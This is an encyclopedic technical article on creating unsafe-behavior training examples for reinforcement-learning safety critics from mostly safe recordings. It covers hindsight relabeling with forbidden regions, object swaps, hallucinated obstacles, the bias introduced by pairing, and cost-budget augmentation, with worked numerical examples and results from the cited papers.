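# Counterfactual and hindsight augmentation of constraint-violation data in reinforcement learning

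## Safety critics and the parts of a recorded transition

Counterfactual and hindsight augmentation of constraint-violation data is a group of reinforcement learning techniques that create examples of unsafe behavior from recordings in which little or nothing went wrong. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state, by trial and error using a numerical reward. A robot or a car must also avoid actions that cause damage. One common aid is a safety critic, a learned function that estimates the risk or amount of future constraint violation for a given state and action. A safety critic learns from examples of violations, but recording these means letting a real machine hit things, so researchers prefer to alter existing recordings. An altered recording helps only if its new label is true, which depends on a causal assumption about what would have happened in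 the altered situation.

### Cost and the safety critic

The usual mathematical frame is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state, whose probabilities depend only on the present state and the action. A separate signal, the cost, marks the steps that violate a constraint, usually with 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. In the version that *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, the task over H steps is to

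maximize E[r₁ + … + r_H] subject to E[c₁ + … + c_H] ≤ κ

where r is reward, c is cost, E is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces, and κ is the cost limit. In this formula the limit binds the policy's average total cost, so a single trajectory may go over κ while the policy still satisfies the constraint. When the task is to label recorded trajectories one by one, the cost limit is instead the total cost that a trajectory may accumulate before it counts as unsafe. Other versions discount, that is, they multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ for some γ a little below 1. The limit then has to be on the same scale, and *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes that many tasks nevertheless set it as an undiscounted sum. The difference is large: with γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 adds less than 0.01 to the discounted total and a full 1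 to the plain one.

An agent may still violate a constraint when the designer subtracts a penalty from the reward for each violation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a collision penalty of −100. The agent may choose the collision anyway if it expects more reward elsewhere, or if the designer scaled the penalty badly. A cost limit prevents the agent from trading violations for reward, but a limit on the average cost is still a fairly weak requirement. A policy that crashes once in a hundred drives has an expected cost of 0.01 and satisfies any limit above that. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) contrasts such a limit with the stricter requirement of safety at every step. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that the two requirements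 are the same when the limit is zero, because costs are never negative and so average zero only if every cost is zero.

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a safety critic Q for simulated robots with the recursion

Q(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

The critic's value is 1 if the state s violates the constraint. Otherwise it is the discounted average of the value at the next state s′ and the policy's action a′ there. Training on many transitions carries the failure signal backward from the violation to the step before it, and so on. Other critics add up all future costs, or take the worst value of a continuous measure such as the distance to an obstacle. Training any of these critics requires some transitions in which something goes wrong.

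### A braking car and its three labels

A car drives toward a fixed obstacle at 10 m/s and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its braking rate, so it needs at least 100/10 = 10 m to stop. At 20 m from the obstacle the car is safe, with 10 m to spare. At 8 m it has not hit anything and its cost is 0, but even with full braking it will hit the obstacle after about 1.1 seconds, at roughly 4.5 m/s. The state at 8 m is infeasible, meaning that it violates no constraint yet but no action sequence from it avoids a violation. The safety boundary is the border between states from which violation can still be avoided and states from which it cannot. For a car at 10 m/s, this boundary is 10 m from the obstacle.

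Yang and colleagues work through the same scene with brakes twice as strong. The car then stops from 10 m/s within 5 m, so the state at 8 m is feasible. A single recorded state and the constraint are enough to check whether the state is "violating now", but whether it is "infeasible" also depends on the dynamics and on every action the driver might have taken. A recorded crash therefore does not show that the states before it were infeasible. A driver who starts 20 m away and never brakes also crashes, although any attentive driver could have avoided the crash from there.

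The label "over the cost limit" applies to a whole recorded trajectory. Suppose a car must stay at least 2 m from an obstacle, each 0.1-second step inside that margin adds a cost of 1, and the cost limit is 10. A car that creeps to 1 m and backs out after six steps inside the margin has violated the constraint six times but is within the limit. If it stays for fifteen steps, it is over. A car at 8 m that can no longer avoid violating the constraint has not yet accumulated any cost. If a crash ends the episode after a single step of cost, the total is 1, well under the limit, so the total is a poor label for collisions.

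A trained critic's output does not exactly match any of these labels. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the value depends on the policy that chose the later actions in the data. If some of the data come from an early, random policy, the critic can rate a cautious action as unsafe only because reckless actions followed it. They therefore train the critic on trajectories from a policy that already rejects the actions the critic rates as too risky. Discounting also lowers the value. For the car at 8 m under full braking, the crash is certain and about eleven steps away, so the recursion gives about 0.9 with γ = 0.99 and about 0.3 with γ = 0.9. A user who reads the output as an undiscounted probability of crashing will set the wrong alarm threshold.

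### Why recordings hold so few violations

Most of these methods train from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. *ARCHER* (2018) credits the idea to Lin in 1992. Reusing old transitions requires off-policy learning, in which an algorithm learns about one policy from data produced by another, the behavior policy. In the offline setting, the agent learns only from the buffer and collects no new data. Off-policy learning also allows augmentation, because the algorithm does not require its own policy to have produced a transition. A generated transition can therefore be added to the buffer, provided the real environment could have produced it.

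Learning to be safe "requires visiting unsafe states", as Srinivasan and colleagues put it, but people who run expensive machines prevent those visits. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes robot data collection in which an outside intervention stops the robot whenever it nears an obstacle. The recording ends in a state with cost 0, although inertia alone would have carried the robot from there into a collision. Because recordings are cut off at the safety boundary, where a critic most needs examples, the violations are not missing at random.

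If every recorded cost is 0, then Q = 0 everywhere satisfies the recursion above exactly, so the training error does not show that anything is wrong. In simulated robot tasks, Xue and colleagues found that offline methods trained on violation-free data broke the constraints more often than the same methods did with generated violations added.

### Hindsight experience replay

The techniques described here grew out of an earlier solution to the opposite problem in reinforcement learning, a shortage of successes. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. An ordinary algorithm learns almost nothing from the miss, although it could learn that the same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

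Hindsight experience replay stores each transition with the goal that the agent was pursuing, then stores it again with one or more substitute goals and recomputes the reward for each. In the simplest version, the substitute is the state the episode ended in. The first test was a toy problem in which the state is a string of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 until the string matches a target. A deep Q-network, a standard off-policy learner, solved the problem only up to n = 13 without hindsight replay, but up to n = 50 with it. Other tests used a simulated robot arm that pushed, slid and lifted objects.

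"Hindsight Experience Replay" (Andrychowicz et al.) states the condition that goal relabeling depends on. The goal must influence the agent's actions but not the dynamics of the environment, just as a hockey puck slides the same way wherever the net is.

Hindsight replay relabels a failed trajectory as a success for a different goal, while the safety version relabels a harmless trajectory as a violation of a different constraint. A trajectory that was harmless under the recorded constraint violates any constraint that forbids a place the agent passed through. A safety critic trained on several constraints must take the constraint as an input, just as the value function in hindsight replay takes the goal as an input. Otherwise the same state and action would be labeled both 0 and 1.

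### Mechanisms, noise and two kinds of question

A structural causal model describes which variables depend on which, and this description is needed to judge which alterations are legitimate. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) models a single transition this way, with the parts of the state, action and next state as variables. Each variable has a mechanism, a function that computes it from the variables that directly influence it and a noise term for chance. In the braking car example, the next speed depends on the current speed, the brake pedal and the grip of the road, which serves as noise. An intervention replaces one mechanism with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged, for example by setting the brake to full regardless of what the driver would have done.

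Interventional and counterfactual questions about such a model are easy to confuse. An interventional question is about what happens, on average, if a variable is set to some value. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular episode, with the same chance events, if one thing had been different. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses a car as an example. Whether braking hard will avoid an accident is an interventional question, and whether the hard brake prevented the accident is a counterfactual one.

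The interventional and counterfactual answers can differ numerically. Suppose half of all roads are dry and allow braking at 5 m/s², and half are wet and allow only 4 m/s², so that a car at 10 m/s needs 10 m or 12.5 m to stop. The interventional answer is that half of the cars that brake fully from 11 m crash. Suppose also that in one recorded episode the driver braked fully from 9 m and crashed. The speed fell by 5 m/s every second, so the road must have been dry, and the counterfactual answer is that this car would have stopped if the driver had braked from 11 m. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists the steps of the calculation: infer the noise from what was observed, change the action, and run the model forward with the inferred noise.

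A safety critic needs the average, since the recursion has an expectation over next states in it. Counterfactuals can still serve as training data, because averaging them over the recorded episodes gives back the interventional answer if the causal model is right. That holds for a representative set of episodes and can easily fail for a hand-picked set of crashes. (Whether anyone can know a single counterfactual is a separate difficulty, as causal models that agree on every intervention may disagree about the individual case.)

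Many papers use "counterfactual" for both questions. Pitis and colleagues use the word in their title, though their method changes some variables and resamples the ones that depend on them. Xue and colleagues apply it to the output of a learned dynamics model. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) does separate "what-if" counterfactuals from "hindsight" ones. It is useful to check whether a particular method keeps the noise of the recorded episode or draws new noise.

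### What each operation changes

For a safety critic, a recorded transition has five parts: the constraint in force, the state, the action, the next state and the label. Augmentation operations differ in which of these parts they change.

| Operation | What changes | What must hold for the new label to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Relabeling | Constraint and label | The constraint has no influence on the motion |
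| Swapping objects between recordings | Which objects appear together, and the label | The objects do not affect each other's next state |
| Moving a state or changing an action | State or action, next state and label | The source of the new next state is accurate there |
| Rollout with a learned model | Everything after the starting state | The model stays accurate step after step |

In the recording where the car starts 20 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, it brakes fully and stops after 10 m. The first transition leads to a distance of about 19 m and a speed of 9.5 m/s, with label 0. Relabeling could add a forbidden region, a set of states the agent must not enter, that begins 8 m ahead of the starting point. The recorded positions and speeds stay the same, but the car enters the region after about 1.1 seconds, and the label becomes 1. Because the driver was already braking as hard as possible,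 the starting state is also infeasible under the new constraint. If the driver had braked gently, there would still be a violation, but it would not imply that the starting state was infeasible. Adding the region leaves the dynamics unchanged if it is something like a line on the road, but a concrete wall would change them, because the car could not have traveled the last 2 m.

Pitis and colleagues treat hindsight replay as one member of a larger family, to which they add the swap. Suppose a second recording shows a cyclist crossing the same road. A swap puts that cyclist into the car's recording. This requires no prediction, because the car's next state and the cyclist's next state both really occurred, and only their combination is new. The swap is valid if the car and the cyclist are locally independent, meaning that neither affects the other's next state in the present situation, though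 they may in others. This must hold in both recordings and in the combination, and Pitis and colleagues use local causal models to check it. The most instructive combination for safety has the cyclist directly in front of the car, but there the driver or the cyclist would have reacted to the other, so the swap is not valid.

Moving the car's starting point from 20 m to 8 m from the obstacle makes the recorded next state, 19 m away, false. A new next state has to come from an equation, a simulator or a learned model. Dyna, an older method that Pitis and colleagues place in the same family, also needs a new next state. It keeps the recorded state, tries a new action and computes the result with a learned model. A rollout repeats the prediction many times, and each error becomes part of the input to the next step.

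Relabeling therefore requires the fewest assumptions, swapping requires more, and moving requires the most, but a method that requires more assumptions is not necessarily wrong more often. The braking equation for a car on a dry road is accurate enough that a moved state may well be more reliable than a swap based on a guess about who was watching whom, though nobody has an equation that accurate for a gripper closing on a wet glass.

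## Adding forbidden regions to trajectories after the fact

Relabeling a recorded trajectory with a forbidden region takes four steps and requires no model of the dynamics:

1. Take a recorded trajectory with states s₁, …, s_T and the action that followed each state.
2. Draw a forbidden region b, for example a box with a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate.
3. For every step t, set the cost to 1 if s_t lies inside b and to 0 if it lies outside.
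4. Store the trajectory together with b and the new costs.

Repeating these steps with a thousand different regions can turn one trajectory into a thousand labeled copies, but the copies contain no new motion. If the car in a recording never drove faster than 10 m/s, no choice of region will provide data on what happens at 20 m/s.

The test in the third step can give false labels in two ways. First, a recorded position is usually a single point, such as the center of a gripper, but any part of the body can enter the region. Enlarging the region by the body's half-width before testing corrects for this. Second, positions are recorded only at intervals. A gripper that moves at 1 m/s and is recorded ten times a second travels 10 cm between recordings, so it can cross a forbidden strip 5 cm wide without any recorded position falling inside it. Testing the line between successive positions catches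 the crossing.

With the region as an extra input to the safety critic, the recursion that Srinivasan and colleagues use becomes

Q(s, a, b) = c(s, b) + (1 − c(s, b)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′, b)]

The next state s′ is still the recorded one, but the next action a′ should come from a policy that takes the added region b into account. The cost of each step does not depend on which policy chose the actions, but a label for the whole remaining trajectory is correct only for the behavior policy, whose actions did not depend on b.

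### Storing each trajectory twice

*Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning* (Li and Zitnik, 2025) used this kind of relabeling to train a policy called RADT (Reach-Avoid Decision Transformer). In a reach-avoid task, an agent must reach a goal while staying out of certain regions. RADT is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and it predicts the next action from a prompt followed by the trajectory so far. The prompt contains the forbidden regions, the goal and a success indicator z, which is 1 if the trajectory stays out of every forbidden region and 0 otherwise. After training, the user always sets z to 1 so that RADT predicts actions like those in training trajectories that avoided their forbidden regions.

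The training data come from a random policy with no goal and no regions to avoid. Li and Zitnik take the last state of each trajectory as its goal, as in hindsight experience replay, and then add regions in two passes. In the first pass, they draw boxes with random centers and random widths up to a maximum, and set z according to whether any state of the trajectory falls inside a box. In the second, they copy the trajectory and redraw the boxes until z has the opposite value. Every trajectory therefore appears twice, once with boxes that it avoids and once with boxes that it enters. The states and actions are the same in both copies, so the network can only account for the difference in z by relating the motion to the boxes.

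For the robot arm, Li and Zitnik use the shape of the path to choose the box positions. They compute the path's convex hull, the outline a rubber band would form around it, and a concave hull, which also follows the indentations. The path has a nook wherever the two outlines differ, and they center a box between the two points at the mouth of the nook. The random path then looks like a deliberate detour around the box. In the maze tasks, they sample regions uniformly but only in the open corridors, because a region inside a wall could lead the network to confuse places the agent should avoid with places it cannot enter.

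The training loss adds the error in the predicted action to the error in predicting, at each step, whether the current state is inside a box.

Li and Zitnik also retrained the model with parts of the method removed. With the full method, the arm spent 4.9% of its steps inside the forbidden box. Without the success indicator, it spent 62.9%. When they trained only on trajectories that avoided their boxes, the figure was 61.4%, so the network learned very little avoidance from those trajectories alone. This is fairly direct support for adding violations to the data, at least when the aim is to train a policy. When they replaced the hindsight boxes with the boxes that had been in the simulator during recording, the arm spent 37.2% of its steps inside. This last comparison is harder to interpret because it both moves the boxes and removes the pairing.

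### The robot-arm and maze results

For the arm tests, Li and Zitnik recorded 2 million steps of random motion and drew training boxes up to 0.16 wide, in the simulator's units of length. They then tested the same model on boxes up to 0.24 wide. A cube of that width has about 3.4 times the volume of the largest training box.

Two of the methods that Li and Zitnik compared with RADT also try to avoid regions. AM-Lag adds a penalty for violations to an existing method for reaching goals from offline data. RbSL (Recovery-based Supervised Learning) comes from *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy* by Cao, Yan and colleagues (2024). Both methods receive the center of the box as an input, but its width appears only in the cost function used in training, so they had to be retrained for every width. The table gives the share of steps that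 the arm spent inside the box, averaged over three training runs.

| Box width | RADT, trained once on widths up to 0.16 | AM-Lag, retrained for each width | RbSL, retrained for each width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.049 | 0.011 | 0.362 |
| 0.18 | 0.107 | 0.110 | 0.484 |
| 0.20 | 0.164 | 0.255 | 0.571 |
| 0.22 | 0.247 | 0.387 | 0.640 |
| 0.24 | 0.409 | 0.457 | 0.701 |

AM-Lag was clearly better at avoiding the box at the training width. RADT did better at widths of 0.20 and above, although AM-Lag had trained on boxes of those sizes and RADT had not. RADT also reached the goal in at least 97.8% of episodes at every width, against about 95% for AM-Lag. So a model that takes the region as an input can transfer to larger regions without retraining. RADT's policy is still not safe, because at a width of 0.24 the arm spent 41% of its steps inside the box, compared with 46% for AM-Lag.

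The share of steps spent in a forbidden region is also a lenient measure when a single entry can do the damage. Li and Zitnik chose it because a policy can keep its total cost low by crossing the region quickly, but a policy can also lower the share by taking more steps outside the region. Five steps inside are half of a 10-step trajectory but only a tenth of a 50-step one. In an additional test in the mazes, they ended each episode at the first entry into a region and counted it as a failure. With one region in the U-shaped maze, RADT had spent 1.5% of its steps inside in the original test, but it failed in 10.3% of episodes in this one. With seven regions, more than it had seen in training, it had spent 12.7% of its steps inside and failed in 59.1% of episodes. AM-Lag, retrained for seven regions, failed in 56.3%.

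Li and Zitnik saved a version of the model every 100 training steps, ran each version in the simulator and, among those that reached the goal often enough, kept the one that spent the least time inside the forbidden regions. They did the same for the other methods, so the comparison is fair, but selecting a model this way on a real machine would cause violations.

RADT's results are indirect evidence about training a safety critic. RADT outputs actions, and its only output about regions is whether the current state is inside one, which depends on geometry and doesn't require predicting future states. The results make it plausible that random recordings with added regions contain enough information to train a critic, but Li and Zitnik did not train one or compare any predicted risk with how often violations occurred.

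### Regions that would have changed the motion

Relabeling a trajectory with a forbidden region gives correct labels if the region does not affect the motion. Li and Zitnik ensured this by letting the arm pass through the boxes. Their driving example is a road with construction traffic, which a car can use but is better off avoiding that day.

A solid obstacle would have changed the motion, but how much that matters depends on what the critic predicts. Suppose a recorded arm movement of 50 steps enters an added box at step 21 and leaves it after 8 steps. If the box is only a marked-off volume, the total cost is 8. If it is a steel block, the arm might press against it until the episode ends, for 30 steps of contact, or bounce off after one. The true total can't be determined from the recording. The time of first contact is still correct, since nothing touched the arm before step 21. A critic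 that uses the recursion above needs only the first contact, because the factor 1 − c(s, b) removes everything after the first violation. It can therefore learn from solid obstacles added to recordings of empty space, provided that the programmer cuts each trajectory at the contact.

An obstacle can also change the motion before any contact, because the agent sees it. A driver who notices a wall brakes, so the recorded crash into an imaginary wall does not show what that driver would have done. This does less damage to a critic than one might expect. A single transition records where a certain action led from a certain state, and that remains true whatever the reason for the action. The state itself may become false, however. If it includes a laser scan of the room, the recorded scan shows an empty room, and a critic that trains on it will learn to predict collisions with things that the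 scan does not contain. The programmer then has to compute a new scan with the obstacle in it. (Another person in the room might also have walked differently because of the obstacle, and no correction to the scan can repair that.)

Cao and colleagues instead put obstacles in the simulator while recording. They used four standard tasks for a simulated arm and collected 2 million transitions per dataset, either from a random policy or from a trained expert with added noise. Li and Zitnik point out that the arm cannot pass through these obstacles, so no trajectory in the data goes through a forbidden region. An arm that heads for an obstacle gets stuck at its surface and misses the goal, so every trajectory that reaches the goal has avoided the obstacle. A method that only imitates successful trajectories therefore learns to avoid obstacles to some extent without learning anything about forbidden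 regions.

The data do contain violations, though. Cao and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to any step where the gap between the moving object and the obstacle is at most 0.05 in every direction, which includes both contact and near contact. These labels come from the simulator's physics, and the data also show how the arm moved after hitting something, which a box added afterwards cannot provide. However, the obstacle must be present during recording, so a real robot would physically hit it.

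RbSL also contains an actual safety critic, a network that Cao and colleagues train with the same kind of recursion. When its predicted cost for the planned action exceeds a limit, a separate recovery policy takes over and steers away from the obstacle. In the reaching task with purely random data, RbSL reached every goal with an average total cost of 0.21 per episode, while a method that ignores obstacles reached 99% of the goals with a cost of 6.3. In Li and Zitnik's version of the task, where the arm can pass through the box, RbSL spent 36% of its steps inside. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the worse result suggests that solid obstacles had helped keep RbSL's cost low in the original task. The passable box cannot fully explain the difference, since AM-Lag spent only 1.1% of its steps inside one of the same width.

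### Why paired regions exaggerate the risk

Even when the region has no effect on the motion and every label is true, a critic can still learn the wrong probabilities from the data if the choice of region for a trajectory depended on how that trajectory ended. For example, suppose a floor is divided into K cells, and an action takes a robot into cell R with probability 0.1 and into cell L otherwise. If R is forbidden, the risk of the action is 10%.

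Now a programmer stores each trajectory twice, once with the cell that it entered, labeled as a violation, and once with a random cell that it avoided, labeled as safe. Take 1,000 trajectories and K = 10. About 100 trajectories end in R, and each adds a violation to the records in which R is forbidden. The other 900 end in L. Each of them picks one of its nine avoided cells at random, so about 100 pick R and add a safe record. Half of the records with R forbidden are therefore violations, and a critic that fits them perfectly will output 50%. For any number of cells,

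apparent risk of R = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/(K − 1))

The result is the correct 10% with two cells, but about 92% with 100 cells. The error arises because a trajectory that ends in R is always stored with R, while one that ends in L has only a 1/(K − 1) chance of being stored with R.

Pairing multiplies the odds of a violation by K − 1. The true odds here are 1 to 9, and with ten cells they become 1 to 1. A risk of exactly 0 or 1 does not change, so the error disappears when the state and the action fully determine the outcome. Pairing also preserves the ranking of actions by risk for a given forbidden cell, so a robot that always takes the least risky action will behave just as well with the inflated numbers. But a robot that hands over to a recovery policy whenever the estimated risk exceeds 30% will do so for an action whose true risk is 10%.

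The programmer can avoid the error by choosing the forbidden cell at random, without looking at the outcome. Each of the ten cells is then equally likely to be paired with each trajectory. About 100 of the 1,000 trajectories are assigned R, about 10 of those ended in R, and the critic learns the correct violation rate of 10%. The drawback is that with K cells, only one record in K is a violation, and relabeling was meant to fix a shortage of violations.

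Reweighting keeps the balanced pairs and corrects the proportions. In the example, each safe record counts K − 1 = 9 times as much as a violation. The records with R forbidden then amount to 100 violations and 900 safe outcomes, which restores the 10% violation rate. If the boxes differ in size, the programmer can estimate the fraction q of randomly drawn boxes that each trajectory enters, then weight its violation record by q and its safe record by 1 − q. Training must use these weights because the recursion averages over the same skewed records and will not remove the error.

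This is an idealized model of pairing, not a measurement of RADT. The two passes that Li and Zitnik use would produce exactly these pairs if the regions were single cells, but their boxes overlap and vary in size, and placing boxes in the nooks of a path makes the choice of box depend on the outcome in another way. The model also suggests why RADT could work well despite the pairing. Every trajectory that avoids R has the same chance, one in K − 1, of being stored with R as a success. Pairing therefore does not distort the mixture of actions among those successes, which RADT imitates when the user sets z to 1. It distorts only the proportion of successes to failures. A critic needs that proportion but a policy of this kind does not, so good results from RADT are not evidence that a critic can train on unweighted pairs.

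In one task, Li and Zitnik drew regions without regard to the individual outcome. The task simulates 15 genes in the developing mouse heart, each switched on or off. An action flips one gene, and ten random updates follow, so the same action can lead to different states. They used the eight most common states in the whole dataset as forbidden regions. About half of the trajectories avoided their region on the first pass, which made the second pass unnecessary. This is their only task with random transitions, where the selection error would otherwise have been hardest to avoid.

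### Obstacles around a safe maneuver

A related group of methods, called learning from hallucination, also adds obstacles to finished recordings, but places them where the robot did not go. In *Toward Agile Maneuvers in Highly Constrained Spaces*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2020) wanted a wheeled robot to drive through gaps barely wider than itself. Practicing in such gaps causes collisions, and even people find the driving difficult to demonstrate, so they drove a simulated robot at random in an empty space for less than four minutes. They then treated everything outside the robot's path as an obstacle and computed the laser scan the robot would have received. The recorded turn was the only one possible among these obstacles, so a network could learn to produce that turn from that scan.

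Xiao and colleagues assume that each command always has the same effect, so the free space around the path has to be wider if the robot might slip. They tested the trained robot on a real obstacle course whose narrowest gaps were about 1.3 times the size of the robot. It finished nine of ten runs without a collision and touched an obstacle gently in the other. The robot's standard planner got stuck in all ten. A separate program helped the network by simulating each command with added noise, slowing the robot down when many of the simulated paths hit something, and starting a recovery maneuver if a collision was coming. A network that learned from human demonstrations on the same course, with the same recovery maneuver, finished only two runs without a collision.

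Because the network had trained only in the tightest possible corridors, the robot also needed an imaginary corridor while driving, even in an open field. Xiao, Liu and Stone (2020), in *Agile Robot Navigation through Hallucinated Learning and Sober Deployment*, removed this requirement by starting from the smallest obstacle that explains the maneuver. They assume that the robot takes the shortest free path. If it drives from a start to a turning point and then to a goal, some obstacle must touch the turning point, or the robot could have cut the corner. Obstacles must also block the shorter routes on the other side of the straight line from start to goal. A thin barrier from the turning point to its mirror image across that line is enough. Training then adds many obstacles that leave the recorded path optimal, so the network learns from both open and crowded surroundings and can use the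 real laser scan when the robot drives.

For a safety critic, these methods supply examples of near misses with a cost of 0. Without them, a critic whose only close-range examples are collisions may learn that every close pass is dangerous. Training a critic also requires weaker assumptions than training a planner, which was the methods' original purpose. For a planner, the obstacles must make the recorded maneuver the best one, which depends on the planner's objective, whereas for a critic the robot only has to miss them. But because the methods place every obstacle so that the robot misses it, they produce no violations. A critic trained only on their output could again fit the data perfectly by predicting Q = 0 everywhere.

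### Moving obstacles and critical points

Moving obstacles are harder to add because each one needs a whole path through time. *Learning from Hallucinating Critical Points for Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (Abdul Ghani, Lee and Xiao, 2025) describes a problem with the previous version, Dyna-LfLH, which trained a network to generate obstacles with positions and velocities that would make a recorded maneuver optimal. The network tended toward mode collapse, repeatedly producing much the same few obstacles. An earlier version for static obstacles had partly compensated for this by generating more of them.

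Adding more moving obstacles creates a different problem, because each one has to miss the robot along its entire recorded path. With one obstacle crossing from the left, the robot could pass in front of it or behind it, and the recorded maneuver shows the correct choice. Dozens of obstacles that all miss the robot fill most of the remaining space and leave a moving corridor around it. The network can then reproduce the maneuver by staying in the corridor, without predicting where any obstacle will be in two seconds, so the crowded scenes no longer require it to decide how to avoid an obstacle.

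The newer method needs only a few obstacles per scene. Abdul Ghani and colleagues reason that an obstacle constrains the robot only while it is close, so they look for critical points. A critical point is a place and a time at which an obstacle must be present for the recorded maneuver to make sense. Finding the points takes two stages:

- In the first stage, a network proposes ten circular obstacles that stay in place for the whole recording, which lasts about 5 seconds. A conventional planner computes the best path around them, and training adjusts the obstacles until this path matches the recorded one.
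- In the second stage, the network learns when each obstacle matters. At first every obstacle is present all the time, and training gradually reduces its presence to a single time step.

They then keep only obstacles that noticeably improve the match with the recorded path, at most seven per scene. Through each critical point they draw straight obstacle paths with random directions and speeds between 1 and 2 m/s, and discard any that would hit the robot. They repeat this to make 50 scenes from each recorded maneuver. Because the variety now comes from random sampling, mode collapse in the network no longer limits it. They also add up to 20 random obstacles that miss the robot, as noise. The maneuver is only approximately optimal in these scenes, because each obstacle had to be in the right place for just one moment.

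Abdul Ghani and colleagues measured variety by dividing the possible combinations of an obstacle's distance, direction, speed and heading into small bins and counting how many bins contained at least one example. The critical-point data filled 62.21% of the bins and the Dyna-LfLH data 11.05%. The effect on driving was much smaller. In 120 simulated runs with each dataset among moving obstacles, the robot succeeded in 37 (30.83%) with the critical-point data and 27 (22.5%) with the Dyna-LfLH data, a difference that could be due to chance. On the hardest courses, with 10 to 20 fast obstacles, the robot did worse with the critical-point data. Abdul Ghani and colleagues suggest that scenes built from a few relevant obstacles may not prepare the robot for many at once, and their measure of variety considers each obstacle separately.

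The discarded obstacle paths are the examples a safety critic lacks. Each one hits the recorded robot, so the programmer could cut the trajectory at the first contact and store it as a violation. The label would be correct for an obstacle that doesn't react to the robot, such as a ball rolling across the floor, but could easily be wrong for a pedestrian, who might have stepped aside. The proportion of collisions in such data would also be arbitrary, because the critical points were chosen to lie close to the path without touching it. To learn how likely a collision is, the critic would still need obstacles sampled independently of the robot's path, with positions, directions and speeds that match those it will meet in use.

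## Changing the cost limit and tracing a violation back to earlier steps

A programmer can also relabel a trajectory by changing only the cost limit, without adding a region. For example, a six-step trajectory with costs 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1 never violates a limit of 5. It exceeds a limit of 2 at step 6, when the total cost reaches 3, and a limit of 0 at step 3.

Changing the limit does not require recomputing any cost, so the geometric errors of added regions cannot occur. However, a recording with three violations has only four possible outcomes (over the limit from step 3, from step 5, from step 6, or never), no matter how many limits the programmer tries. A recording with no violations stays within every limit, so changing the limit cannot create unsafe examples from it.

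### The remaining budget

The remaining budget b is the part of the limit that the agent has not used yet. It starts at the limit and falls by the cost of each step:

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − cₜ

The trajectory is over the limit once the budget is negative. For the six-step recording, the budget after each step is:

| Step | Cost | Limit 5 | Limit 2 | Limit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
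| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −3 |

The budget has to be part of the state because the same position can be safe or unsafe depending on what happened earlier. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that crosses a hazardous area and incurs a cost for every moment inside it. Suppose the limit is 10 and two paths through the area intersect. One path costs 7 before the intersection and 3 after it, and the other costs 2 before and 8 after, so both stay within the limit. A robot that arrives on the first path and leaves on the second incurs a cost of 15. A policy or safety critic that receives only the position cannot determine whether taking the second path from the intersection would exceed the limit.

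Sootla and colleagues used the budget to make training safer, not to relabel recordings. Their method starts with a strict limit and gradually relaxes it, because they had observed smaller bursts of cost during training when budgets were low. If later costs are discounted, their rule for updating the budget is bₜ₊₁ = (bₜ − cₜ)/γ. It divides by γ because a cost of 1 at the next step uses only γ of the current budget. For limits on the undiscounted sum of costs, Liu, Li and Zhang's *C2IQL* reconstructs that sum from the critic's discounted values.

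Whether a policy benefits from knowing the budget depends on the kind of limit. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*, compared policies that did and did not know the accumulated cost in a small ten-step problem with a limit of 15. When the limit applied to the average cost, both kinds of policy reached a best return of 15.00. When it applied to the average cost of the worst half of trajectories, knowing the accumulated cost raised the best return from 12.07 to 14.40, and for the worst tenth from 9.40 to 13.93. Sootla and colleagues argue that the budget is often crucial for average limits too. With either kind of limit, a critic that predicts whether an individual trajectory will exceed its limit needs to know how much of the limit is left.

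### Storing one transition with many budgets

A transition from state s to state s′ with action a and cost c becomes a transition from (s, b) to (s′, b − c), and the programmer can choose any b. Step 5 of the example, with a cost of 1, is a violation if the budget before it is 0. With a budget of 1 it uses up the last of the allowance, and with a budget of 4 it leaves 3. A critic for the risk of going over the limit can learn from all three copies with the recursion

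Q(s, b, a) = 1 if c > b, and otherwise γ · E[Q(s′, b − c, a′)]

For b = 0, this is the same as the recursion for a first violation that Srinivasan and colleagues use.

A critic that predicts the total future cost doesn't need these copies if it predicts the cost of acting as cautiously as possible from then on. The most cautious behavior is the same whatever the budget, so a single prediction can be compared with every budget. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, train such a critic on the original data, ignoring the reward. They allow an action if its predicted minimum cost is within the budget. Then they draw a random budget for each transition, between this minimum and the largest possible total cost, and train a policy for reward on the transitions with these budgets attached. Every transition has budgets in this range, so they discard none of the data. But they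 only draw budgets under which the recorded action is acceptable. This works for training a policy, but a critic that predicts the risk of exceeding the limit must also be trained on smaller budgets, under which the action is a violation.

Because the prediction is an average, it can also be within the budget although some of the trajectories go over.

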